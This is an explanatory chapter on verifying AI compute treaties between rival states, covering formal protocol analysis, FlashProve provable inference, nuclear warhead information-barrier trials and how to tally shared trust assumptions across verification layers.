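Needham–Schroeder was in print for 17 years before Lowe published his attack on it. Researchers now use software to search for such attacks, or to check a proof that none exists. Cremers, Dax and Naska found the SPDM flaw this way. The software examines a *model*, which describes the protocol and what an attacker can do. A person has to write the model and state the property it should have.

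### Two families of tools

*Symbolic* tools, such as ProVerif and Tamarin, treat cryptography as perfect, so an attacker can decrypt a message with the right key but otherwise learns nothing from it. The attacker also controls the network and can open any number of sessions and interleave them freely. Tamarin starts from a violation of the property and works backwards through the steps that must have led to it, until it finds an attack or runs out of cases. ProVerif translates the model into logical rules that can apply any number of times, so it sometimes reports a false attack that repeats a step which can happen only once. No algorithm can settle every protocol for unlimited sessions, so either tool may run forever or need hints.

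Machine-checked analysis misses some attacks if the modeller treats cryptography as perfect. State A copied State B's Pedersen commitment by adding $sG_2$ to it, and an analysis whose model leaves out that arithmetic would miss both this attack and the 257th blind signature. If the model has a rule that nobody can prove a false statement, the tool can't detect that a value is missing from a Fiat–Shamir hash.

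*Computational* tools treat messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any efficient program. They check proofs that the attacker's chance of success stays below a stated bound. CryptoVerif finds many proof steps automatically, while EasyCrypt and SSProve mainly check steps that a person has written. These proofs rest on weaker idealisations but take more work.

### The training run as a model

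A symbolic model of the training example needs two events. $\text{Ran}(c, h, n)$ means that chip $c$ received challenge $n$ and then carried out the segment whose statement has hash $h$. $\text{Accept}(c, h, n)$ means that State B gives the chip credit for that segment. The property to check is

$$\text{Accept}(c,h,n) \text{ at time } i \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Ran}(c,h,n) \text{ at some time } j < i .$$

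The attacker is State A. It controls everything except the chips' keys and State B's computer, and it can prove any true statement for which it has the data. Suppose the chip signs the challenge $n$ and the measurement $m$ of the approved software, but omits $h$. The tool would then return a trace like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | State B sends challenge $n$ for the segment with hash $h$ |
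| 2 | State A passes $n$ to chip $c$, with data for a forbidden segment $h'$ |
| 3 | The chip runs that segment, which records $\text{Ran}(c,h',n)$, and signs $(n, m)$ |
| 4 | State A proves statement $h$ using last year's checkpoints |
| 5 | The signature and the proof both pass, which records $\text{Accept}(c,h,n)$ |

The trace contains no $\text{Ran}(c,h,n)$, so the property is false. If the chip also signs $h$, State B rejects the evidence at step 5, and the tool can prove the property for any number of chips and segments.

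Suppose the modeller adds a rule that lets State A extract a chip's key. The tool finds a new attack, in which State A extracts the key and signs whatever it likes. The modeller can restore the proof only by weakening the property to "the chip ran the segment, or State A had extracted its key". The weaker proof is still useful, because it shows that extracting one chip's key doesn't help State A forge another chip's evidence. But it doesn't show how hard it is to extract a key.

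The modeller also decides what $\text{Ran}$ means. If the real software only loads a checkpoint, but the model treats this as running the segment, then the property holds in the model but the real system still accepts last year's run.

### A probability bound for the same protocol

A computational proof of the same claim changes the protocol in small steps and bounds the effect of each one. State A wins if State B credits a chip with a segment it didn't run, or credits one run twice. Let there be $N$ chips and $q$ challenges of 256 bits each. The first step assumes that no two challenges are equal, which is wrong with probability at most $q^2/2^{257}$. The second makes State B reject every signature that the chip didn't produce, which changes the outcome only if State A has forged one. State A then can't win, so

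$$\Pr[\text{State A wins}] \;\le\; \frac{q^2}{2^{257}} + N\varepsilon_{\text{sig}} ,$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{sig}}$ is the chance of forging a signature under one chip's key. With 10,000 chips that each report on 1,000 segments, $q$ is ten million and the first term is about $2^{-210}$. If $\varepsilon_{\text{sig}}$ is $2^{-100}$, the total is about $2^{-87}$.

In 2025 Sara Zain and colleagues published a machine-checked proof of this kind for remote attestation, using SSProve. They proved that anyone who can forge an attestation can also forge a digital signature, so the attestation protocol adds no weakness of its own. They did not manage to prove the signature's own building blocks secure in the same way. Their theorem assumes that the key stays secret, so it doesn't conflict with the 2025 attacks that read keys from a server's memory.

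### TLS 1.3 before and after its release

Researchers analysed TLS 1.3 while its designers could still change it. In 2016 Cremers and colleagues modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin and proved its main properties. They then added to the model a proposed feature that let a server ask for the client's signature later in a session, and found an attack. The client's signature did not cover enough of the session to identify the server. A dishonest server could forward another server's request to the client, send the signature back to that server, and impersonate the client. The designers changed the draft to prevent this. Other researchers analysed later drafts with ProVerif and CryptoVerif.

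The final standard came out in 2018, and in 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published an attack that these analyses had missed. It affects two machines that share a secret and can each act as client or server. An attacker sends one machine's messages back to it, so the machine opens a session with itself but treats it as a session with its partner. If State B had two inspection computers that shared a secret, State A could trick one computer into accepting that computer's own status report as the other's. Drucker and Gueron traced the oversight to the models, which left out the case where one machine uses the same shared secret in both roles.

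### Proofs about combined protocols

A tool that examines one protocol at a time can't find attacks that need a second one. *Protocol Composition Logic*, developed in the 2000s, was an attempt to make proofs reusable. Its basic formula, $\theta\,[P]\,\varphi$, means that if $\theta$ is true before an honest party carries out the steps $P$, then $\varphi$ is true afterwards, whatever the attacker does. Two proofs combine if the first ends where the second begins:

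$$\theta\,[P]\,\varphi \;\text{ and }\; \varphi\,[Q]\,\psi \quad\text{give}\quad \theta\,[P;Q]\,\psi .$$

For protocols that run side by side, each proof lists the rules it relies on, such as "a chip signs a message with tag 1 only after finishing a segment". A new protocol is safe to add if it obeys every listed rule. The designers of a chip that uses one key for several purposes could then add a protocol without repeating the old proofs.

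Researchers used the logic to analyse TLS and the wireless standard 802.11i. In 2008 Cremers reported that some of its axioms were unsound and that some published proofs couldn't be carried out in the logic as defined. He proposed repairs for some of the problems. Checking each step of a proof doesn't guarantee its conclusion if an axiom is false. SSProve reduces this risk because its developers proved its rules in Rocq, a general-purpose proof assistant, instead of adding them as axioms.

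Canetti, Stoughton and Varia introduced EasyUC in 2019 to check universal composability proofs with EasyCrypt. They first proved that a Diffie–Hellman key exchange realises an ideal key exchange, and then that a message XORed with an ideally exchanged key is as safe as one that a trusted referee delivers. They combined the two proofs mechanically, a step that the composition theorem had long justified on paper. Their example sends one message and assumes authenticated channels, so it is much smaller than a protocol for verifying a training run.

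### FlashProve

Anthropic released a much larger machine-checked system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. A model provider publishes a commitment to the weights and can then attach a short zero-knowledge proof to each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check that the committed model produced the reply. FlashProve covers inference, so it wouldn't prove a training run.

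The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so only about 17 billion of its parameters are active for each token (a word or piece of a word).

| Task | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Storing a proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
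| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a common inference program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At its reported speed, FlashProve would prove that many tokens in about nine seconds.

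State B would do better to check 24 proofs at once, one per thread, than to use all 24 threads on one proof. With enough memory, the computer could check a million proofs this way in about ten days.

### The paper, the formal protocol and the code

The FlashProve team used Lean, another proof assistant, to prove soundness, zero knowledge and completeness (that honest proofs pass) for single requests. The team has not yet formalised zero knowledge for requests proved in batches, according to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint about a separate system.

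FlashProve has two verifiers. The slow one is written in Lean and has a proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. The fast one is written in C++ and has no such proof, though the two agreed on every test. Help Net Security reports that the system has three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and that the team does not promise they match.

Somebody therefore has to read the theorem statements in Lean. Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but not that the theorem is the one State B needs. If the formal statement accidentally omitted the prompt, for instance, the proof could be valid and State A could still present a harmless reply as the answer to a dangerous question. The team provides a visualiser to help people read the statements.

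Agreement on tests is modest evidence that the C++ verifier is correct, since honest proofs also passed the verifiers that left values out of their hashes. State B could use the C++ verifier for daily work and the Lean verifier to recheck a random sample of proofs and any disputed proof. A forgery that relied on a C++ bug would fail the Lean check.

The prover has no formal guarantee either, but this matters more to State A. A bug in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, because the soundness theorem already allows for dishonest provers. But a bug that made the prover reuse a random number that should have been fresh could reveal State A's weights. Infobae adds that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left outside the scope of this version.

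Proofs can cover running code. The Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a project in which AI agents proved that a compiled version of Signal's encryption library matches its specification. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the mathematics behind the protocol and 5.3 million to connect it to the processor's instructions. They referred about 1% of the codebase to people for review. Because the proof concerns the compiled program, a compiler error can't invalidate it. But the proof still assumes that the processor behaves as the Lean code describes, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can read the server's memory.

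AI systems also make it easier to formalise the mathematics. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Anthropic's model to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to some hash-based proof systems. VEIL relies on thirty pages of unreviewed arguments. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough peer review.

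### Integer arithmetic and ordinary inference

FlashProve's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only integers and chooses each token by a fixed rule. Ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, which computers round at each step, and often picks tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared the integer model with 192 stored replies from ordinary inference. None of the replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

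Small differences at each token can cause this. If each token independently had a 99% chance of matching between the two versions, a 500-token reply would match in full less than 1% of the time. The mismatch is therefore not evidence that anyone substituted a different model.

State A could avoid the problem by serving the integer version to its users. State B could instead use a scoring policy that tolerates some deviations, but Ticong notes that passing this weaker test doesn't establish how the text was generated.

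FlashProve-Next tries to prove ordinary floating-point inference instead. It checks random pieces of the computation, allowing each a limited rounding error. Song's 28 Lean modules contain no unfinished proofs, but they don't connect the code that builds the circuits to the formal protocol. They also don't prove the rounding limits, which rest on experiments. In one experiment, a default setting in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, caused 2,268 of 3,024 rows in the affected calculations to exceed the limit, by up to 31 times. An honest provider using that setting would fail the check. Song's design requires a more precise setting, which slows inference by 1 to 3%.

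Under its default thresholds, the theorem in FlashProve-Next also allows a provider to skip almost half of the committed computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would require more than six times as many samples.

### What a passing analysis leaves to State B

A passing analysis shows that the model has the stated property under its assumptions. Even if FlashProve's theorems and code were both correct, State B would still have to establish several other facts:

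- The commitment belongs to the model that State B meant to check. Ticong points out that a customer needs to get it from a trusted party, not just from the provider.
- The proof covers every token that matters. FlashProve's main benchmark checked one generated token per request, although checking the whole reply made no measurable difference to speed.
- The hash function and the mathematical assumptions are sound in practice as well as in the idealised model.
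- The declared chips did the work, at the declared time. Song says plainly that a FlashProve-Next proof shows possession of a valid record of the computation, and not which GPU performed it.
- The computation was as large as it looks.

The last of these could directly undermine compute accounting. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, which applies when a model's architecture is public but its weights are secret, as with FlashProve. State A could commit to a nominally very large model whose weights are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern. The proofs would be valid, but State A could produce the replies with a small fraction of the computation that State B credited to the declared chips.

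## Field trials of warhead verification equipment

A proof about a computation doesn't show which chips performed it, so State B would need equipment inside State A's data centre, and both states would have to trust it. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. A future treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner would not let them see the design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that no state has yet tried to confirm to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled a warhead.

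### Two demands on one device

A warhead emits gamma rays and neutrons, and measuring them in detail could reveal how much plutonium or uranium it contains and how its parts fit together. An *information barrier* takes this measurement, compares it with agreed criteria, and shows only a pass or a fail. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that the host needs *certification* that nothing except the result can leak out, while the inspector needs *authentication*, evidence that the device is genuine and that its result reflects the real measurement.

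The need to protect secret measurements and the need to check the device make each other harder to meet. If State A is the host and supplies the device, it could hide a switch inside that turns the light green when a technician sends a radio signal. State B would want to take the device apart afterwards, but the memory might still contain the secret measurement. If State A keeps the memory to protect the secret, it may also be withholding evidence of the switch.

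If State B supplies the device, State A has to worry that the device will store the measurement or leak it, perhaps by varying the delay before the light comes on. State A would want to examine the device alone and never give it back. But once State A has been alone with the device, State B can't be sure that State A hasn't altered it.

Designers also have to choose what the device checks. An *attribute* system checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, so a fake with enough plutonium could pass. A *template* system compares the object with an earlier measurement of a reference warhead. The comparison takes minutes instead of hours and works with simpler detectors, but somebody has to store the template, which is secret.

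Equipment has worked under a treaty on an easier task than confirming that a warhead is real. For the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, experts developed a neutron detector that could tell one missile type from another, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

### American attribute and template systems

Sandia National Laboratories developed an attribute system called TRADS for the proposed START III treaty and tested it in 1999 at Pantex, where the United States assembles and dismantles warheads (Seager, 2007). Another American system measured six attributes. It needed four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them, which gave an inspector a lot to authenticate.

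In 2000, American researchers demonstrated an attribute system with a Russian delegation taking part. According to *Third Generation Attribute Measuring System*, the demonstration showed that measurements behind an information barrier were feasible and could meet security certification requirements. This result mainly concerns the host's demand.

Sandia's template system, TRIS, dates from 1999 to 2001. One half of its electronics handles the secret data, and the other half lets only approved messages through. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation System* (2010) lists several weaknesses in the original. The instrument that sorted the detector's signals sat outside the protected case, and one programmable chip contained data that the software checks didn't cover. Sandia completed a second version in 2011 and later redesigned the system again, partly to make certification and authentication easier.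 Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that after thirty years of research, no system had met the demands of both certification and authentication at once.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

In 2007 Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so they had to work without sharing any warhead secrets. Each country built a prototype from the joint design. Each prototype had a gamma-ray detector and a box that showed a green or red light and then deleted the data (Norway and the United Kingdom 2010).

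Britain and Norway tested both prototypes in Norway in June 2009, in an exercise that simulated dismantling a fictional bomb called Odin. Norway played the nuclear state and Britain the inspector. Instead of plutonium, the mock warhead contained cobalt-60, a radioactive material that the prototypes could recognise. The host supplied seals for the containers, and the inspectors added glitter in glue, which forms a random pattern that is hard to copy. The host's staff then attached the seals under the inspectors' supervision. Photographs of the patterns made it possible to check later that each seal was the original.

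Both prototypes worked, but the host supplied all the equipment used inside the dismantlement facility, and the inspectors did not authenticate it during the exercise. The barrier's design does let inspectors ask the host to replace any module before a measurement, then take the old one away to examine. This only works if the host sets out the spares before the inspectors choose. Otherwise, the host could hand over a clean module and install an altered spare. After the measurement, inspectors can examine every module except the one that processes the data, which is where a hidden switch would be most useful to a cheating host.

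A second exercise took place in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Norway as the inspector. The host put security first. It answered only what the inspectors asked, and did not provide plans of the building or discuss how the container was made. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors could not assess the seals or the radiation detector properly, and wondered whether the host could fake the measurement. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. Secrecy about the room and the container was enough to undermine the inspectors' confidence in the device.

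The two countries then adapted the barrier to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold. They tested it in 2012 on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. The barrier could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the two countries had still not settled how to interpret a green light for an unknown object in a working facility.

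### Exercises with more countries

The United States and Britain ran a joint dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that it showed how easily participants could lose confidence in the process. The two countries can exchange classified weapons information under a 1958 agreement, a kind of agreement rival states would not have. The US Department of Energy (2017) credits this ability with allowing increasingly realistic exercises.

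The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership held the LETTERPRESS exercise at RAF Honington, a British air base, in 2017. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), a wider group of more than 25 states, has walked through a whole dismantlement on paper. Its *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* concludes that existing ideas offer a path to multilateral monitoring, although tough challenges remain. Cooperative exercises like these can reveal gaps in a procedure, but they don't show how well it would withstand a host determined to cheat.

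### Duplicate units

Joint design tells both sides what the device should contain, but each side still needs to check that the actual device matches. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspector supply $n$ identical units. The host takes $n-2$ of them apart, and the two sides use the remaining two interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at

$$p = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} .$$

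With ten units, this is 1 in 45, or about 2%. However, the formula gives the chance that two particular units both survive, so it applies only if the cheat needs both. A single altered unit survives with probability $2/n$, or 20% with ten units, and may be enough to leak a secret. Reducing the risk to 1% takes 15 units if the cheat needs two altered units, but 200 if it needs only one.

The calculation also assumes that the host would recognise an alteration. Kowitt and colleagues point out that modern chips can contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

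### Vintage processors and circuits without software

Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped all of them. The processor was designed in the 1970s, so its designers could not have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection device that hadn't been designed yet. It is also too limited to hide much extra software.

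The device records 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them by energy into 12 bins. It then compares the count $M_i$ in each bin with the template's count $T_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i} .$$

A bin that should contain 20,000 counts but has 20,600 adds 18 to the total. The object fails if the total exceeds an agreed threshold, which Kütt and Glaser set at 100 for their tests. They made 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium-137 added, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. At a typical count rate, each measurement would take two to three minutes.

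These were small laboratory sources. The argument from age also doesn't apply to the whole device, because Kütt and Glaser designed two new circuit cards for it. A manufacturer still produces the 6502, so inspectors would have to establish that a particular chip is old or check it against the known design.

Kowitt and colleagues built a device with no processor or software. It has about 500 ordinary electrical components, each large enough to test individually. It sends neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive in two short time windows. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs the neutrons that arrive in one window but not those in the other, so the ratio of the counts falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. A foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam hides the warhead's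 actual ratio from the inspector.

The detector's raw signals, which could reveal secrets, pass through only 15 components. But the test objects were simple plates, and the result uses data from only the two days when the neutron generator was stable. Kowitt and colleagues also do not settle how to authenticate the detector, the cables and the generator.

### A comparison that never records the secret

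*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a protocol designed never to record the secret, rather than to measure it and then hide it. The protocol uses bubble detectors, in which neutrons leave bubbles that people can count without electronics.

Suppose a beam of neutrons through the reference warhead would add 3,200 bubbles to the detector at a certain position, and the agreed total is 5,000. The protocol then works like this:

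1. State A secretly preloads two arrays of detectors. At this position, each array gets $5000 - 3200 = 1800$ bubbles.
2. State B randomly decides which array goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object to be tested.
3. A neutron source exposes both arrays.
4. State B counts the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector has about 5,000, so the image is blank.

Suppose the test object is a fake that would add 3,900 bubbles. State A could preload one array with 1,100 at this position to bring the fake's total to 5,000. But if State B puts that array behind the reference warhead, the totals are 4,300 for the fake and 5,700 for the reference, and State B detects the fraud. State A therefore has a one-half chance of escaping detection. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put State B's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Each round needs a fresh random choice,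 as with State B's coin tosses in Canetti and Fischlin's proof.

The protocol depends on safeguards outside the measurement. An honest host must preload both arrays identically, or a genuine warhead may fail. Both sides must also guard the arrays, so that nobody swaps them once State B has chosen and State B never reads one before its exposure. If State B read a preload of 1,800, it would learn the secret figure of 3,200.

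The reference warhead must also be genuine, because two identical dummies supplied by State A would match in every round. Inspectors could choose a deployed missile at random and watch the host remove its warhead, but they would then have to track it until the measurement, using seals and cameras like those in the UK–Norway exercises.

Repeating the measurement could also reveal secrets. The number of bubbles that neutrons add varies randomly, with a variance roughly equal to its average. If the preload is always exactly 1,800, only the added bubbles, which average 3,200, make the total vary. After 100 repetitions, State B could estimate the variance, and so the secret number, to within about 14%. State A can prevent this by making the preload vary randomly in the same way, so that the variance of the total is always about 5,000.

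This doesn't hide differences between two genuine warheads, which might come from age or manufacturing. A single total has a random error of about 71 bubbles, but the average of 100 totals has an error of only about 7, so a difference of 20 bubbles would be detectable. The states would therefore have to limit the number of rounds, even though more rounds make cheating harder.

Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the method in a laboratory and reported in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that non-electronic detectors could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The experiment used test objects rather than warheads, so it supports the physics of the comparison but not the custody arrangements.

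### What carries over to AI hardware

A device that checked State A's chips might have access to the weights of State A's model, so it would have to meet the same two demands. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems to ones that nuclear arms control has managed. He finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but those systems mostly count missiles and track nuclear material, often with tape measures and scales. Their record is better evidence that State B could count chips than that it could check what the chips compute.

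Joint design and tamper-evident seals carry over fairly well to AI verification. Harack, Trager and colleagues mention in *Verification for International AI Governance* that even glitter and photographs might identify chips if inspectors rarely update the register.

Template matching and duplicate units work less well for AI chips. Harack and colleagues write that there is no known way to image an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. State B could destructively inspect a random sample, which would help if State A had to alter many chips but would probably miss a single altered chip among 10,000. Harack and colleagues suggest that the states could use simpler chips for the checking equipment or build advanced chips together, although manufacturers would resist revealing trade secrets.

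Simpler chips are also slower. The weights of a 13-billion-parameter model take up 26 gigabytes. Even if a 6502 running at a million cycles per second could read one byte per cycle, it would need more than seven hours to read the weights once. The training run produces a checkpoint every 86 minutes, so the checking equipment would need a much faster processor that both states could still inspect.

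Chips also lack the physical signature that makes warhead measurements possible. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A warhead's radiation depends on what it is made of, but a chip can run an approved program one day and a forbidden one the next without changing its hardware. Even if State B could compare a chip perfectly with a trusted one, it would not learn which program the chip had run.

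## Adding up the trust assumptions of a whole system

New checking equipment in State A's data centre would give State B another source of evidence, but it would add little if State A could defeat it in the same way as the others. State B can look for such overlaps by making a list. For each guarantee, it writes down what the guarantee assumes, who could make the assumption false, and which other guarantees need it too. Part of the list for the training example might look like this:

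| Guarantee | What it assumes | Who could falsify it | What else needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestations come from declared chips | The signing keys never left the chips | State A or the chip maker | The link between each proof and a chip |
| Commitments can't change | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Anyone who breaks the hash function | The log, the signatures and the non-interactive proofs |
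| Proofs are sound | The setup was honest and the verifier's code is correct | All the setup's participants together, or anyone who finds a bug | Every other segment proof |
| Readers see one log | Enough witnesses are honest | The witnesses | The dates of all the other evidence |
| Re-runs are accurate | The re-run cluster works as State B expects | State A or the cluster's suppliers | Any sensor data that the cluster analyses |
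| Nobody opens the servers | The guards and cameras do their job | State A or a bribed guard | Attestations, sensors and network taps |

State B then crosses out one assumption at a time, along with every guarantee that depends on it, and works out whether the remaining guarantees would still expose a violation. If it crosses out the assumption about the chips' keys, the commitments, proofs and log remain, but last year's run would pass all three. State B therefore needs some evidence about the chips that doesn't depend on their keys.

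### Two checks and a shared backdoor

Suppose State B checks each segment with both the chip's attestation and a re-run on its own cluster, and each check misses 5% of violations. If the misses are independent, only 0.25% of violations (5% of 5%) escape both checks.

Safeguards may not be independent. To reproduce State A's calculations, State B may want the same type of chip in its own cluster, and a backdoor in that type of chip could falsify both checks. Baker and colleagues warn of this problem and suggest that the prover also convert its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts. A fault that disables several safeguards designers had counted as independent is called a *common-cause failure*.

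Suppose each check misses 5% of violations, and the backdoor causes 2 of those 5 percentage points. Out of 10,000 violations, the backdoor hides 200 from both checks. Each check also misses 300 of the other 9,800, and about 9 of those are missed by both by chance. About 209 violations, or 2.1%, therefore get past both checks.

| Violations that pass, out of 10,000 | Independent checks | Checks with a shared backdoor |
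|---|---|---|
| State B requires both checks to pass | 25 | 209 |
| State B accepts a pass on either check | 975 | 791 |

In general, if each check misses a fraction $p$ of violations and a shared fault causes $s$ of this, both checks miss

$$s + \frac{(p-s)^2}{1-s} .$$

The result can't fall below $s$. A third check with the same backdoor would still leave the total just above 2%, so State B would do better to use a different chip.

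If State B accepts a segment that passes either check, a violation gets through whenever at least one check misses it. With independent checks, this happens 9.75% of the time, almost twice as often as with one check. The backdoor reduces the figure to 7.9%, but only because both checks then miss more of the same violations.

Few designers would choose to let either check suffice, but a fallback mode can have a similar effect. State B might normally require both checks but accept a re-run alone when the attestation service is down. State A runs the building, so it can cause an outage and then face only the re-run, which misses 5%. State B could limit the damage by allowing the fallback for at most ten of the 1,000 segments. Each segment uses 14,400 chip-hours, so State A could hide at most 144,000 chip-hours this way.

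State B would also misread these percentages if it treated violations as random events. Cankaya points out that an attacker can test attacks in secret on a replica of the system and use only those that work reliably. State B would then do better to read the 2% as its estimate of the chance that State A has a working backdoor. If State A cheats only when it has one, every violation it attempts will pass.

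### Six layers with assumptions in common

The most detailed attempt to combine safeguards for AI treaties is the framework that Baker and colleagues published in 2025 as a RAND working paper. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features in the AI chips
- network taps, which record data passing between chips or servers
- analog sensors, which measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
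- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The paper calls these layers "largely independent" and argues that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. To do so, a layer must meet four subgoals: showing that declared work happened as declared, that it followed the rules, that declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large undeclared data centres exist.

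Baker and colleagues note that State A will cheat on whichever subgoal makes cheating easiest. If State B would detect 99% of false declarations but only 70% of hidden data centres, State A will build a hidden data centre, so State B's real detection rate is 70%. Taking the lowest rate as the overall rate doesn't account for the fact that State A could also split a violation into small parts and hide one under each subgoal.

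The three technical layers share several assumptions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of their mechanisms face the same problem of securing everything from the verifier's software down to the hardware, when the verifier may not trust the suppliers. Taps and sensors might also send their data to the same cluster for analysis. The three personnel layers all rely on enough people knowing about a violation for one of them to reveal it, so a small, carefully vetted and closely watched team could defeat all three.

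Suppose, for example, that a system has six layers and each misses 5% of violations. If the layers were independent, only one violation in 64 million would get past all six. But suppose the technical layers share a fault that accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points each layer misses, and the personnel layers share a different fault of the same size. Then about one violation in 2,500 would get past all six. That is still a good result, but it comes almost entirely from having two groups of layers that fail for different reasons.

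Layers can also strengthen each other. State A would need people to find flaws in chips or tamper with them, and any of these people might reveal the violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini, although a violation could involve far fewer people, and automation may reduce the number further. They expect the technical layers to be vulnerable until much more research is done, while the personnel layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. A treaty that took effect soon might therefore depend mainly on the personnel layers, which a small, secretive team could evade.

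### Trusting guards instead of chips

Cankaya's 2026 design, still a working draft, starts from the view that two rival states will never trust the same advanced chip. It works in four steps:

1. Taps on the cables leaving each group of servers hash all the traffic and send the hashes to both states.
2. State A keeps the traffic itself.
3. State B later chooses some of the hashes at random. State A must enter the matching traffic into a sealed computing facility inside its own data centre.
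4. At least three separate computer systems re-run the work and check it against the rules. State A trusts one, State B another and a third party the last. A result leaves the facility only if they agree.

Cankaya claims there is "no need for mutually trusted chips" in this design. The only parts both states have to trust are simple ones they can inspect, such as fibre splitters, which copy a light signal, and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. Even the accelerators that re-run the work can be untrusted, because they receive the inputs but not the output State A claimed, so they can't fake a match to it.

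Random sampling reduces the number of records State B has to check. If 1,000 samples all pass, State B can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of the records are false, however large the data centre is. With 3,000 samples, the limit falls to 0.1%.

But this confidence covers only traffic that passed through a tap. If State A had one untapped cable, the hashes would leave out that cable's traffic, and no number of samples could include it. The taps, the cabling and the sealed facility all depend on the same physical guarding, which Cankaya calls a prerequisite. If the guards fail, State B could lose several guarantees at once.

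The three computer systems also need to be different enough that one flaw doesn't affect them all, so Cankaya asks for components from independent suppliers and little shared code. But if all three ran the same inspection program, a mistake in it would lead them all to the same wrong answer.

The design does not cover hidden data centres. A reader objected that the design would need chip tracking that both states trust, and Cankaya agreed. Another reader argued that exact re-running would force State A to freeze its entire software stack. Cankaya replied that inference normally gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. An early version would therefore not verify the declared run in the training example.

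Scher and Thiergart also argue that physical access can often replace technical mechanisms that don't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, whereas secure chips would take years. This is a reasonable trade, but State B should record it in the list, because each replacement adds a guarantee that fails if the inspectors or cameras fail.

### One chip behind several guarantees

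Baker and colleagues argue that a chip's security features give the clearest view of its work, since other methods rely on inferring it from outside. A chip could sign a certificate for everything it runs, stating which code and data produced each result. In principle, these certificates could meet three of the four subgoals, all except the one that concerns undeclared data centres.

All three would then depend on the chip loading only approved system software and protecting its key. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after production. Replacing 4 million H100 accelerators at \$30,000 each would cost \$120 billion.

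*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways for a chip to measure its own use:

| Design | Case for it | Where one fault could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of small security blocks across the chip | State A would have to disable many of them | The blocks have the same design, so one flaw could affect them all |
| A separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | It is easier to protect physically | The processor is a single point of failure |
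| The performance counters that chips already have | It is the cheapest option | Firmware can access the counters, which engineers built for debugging |

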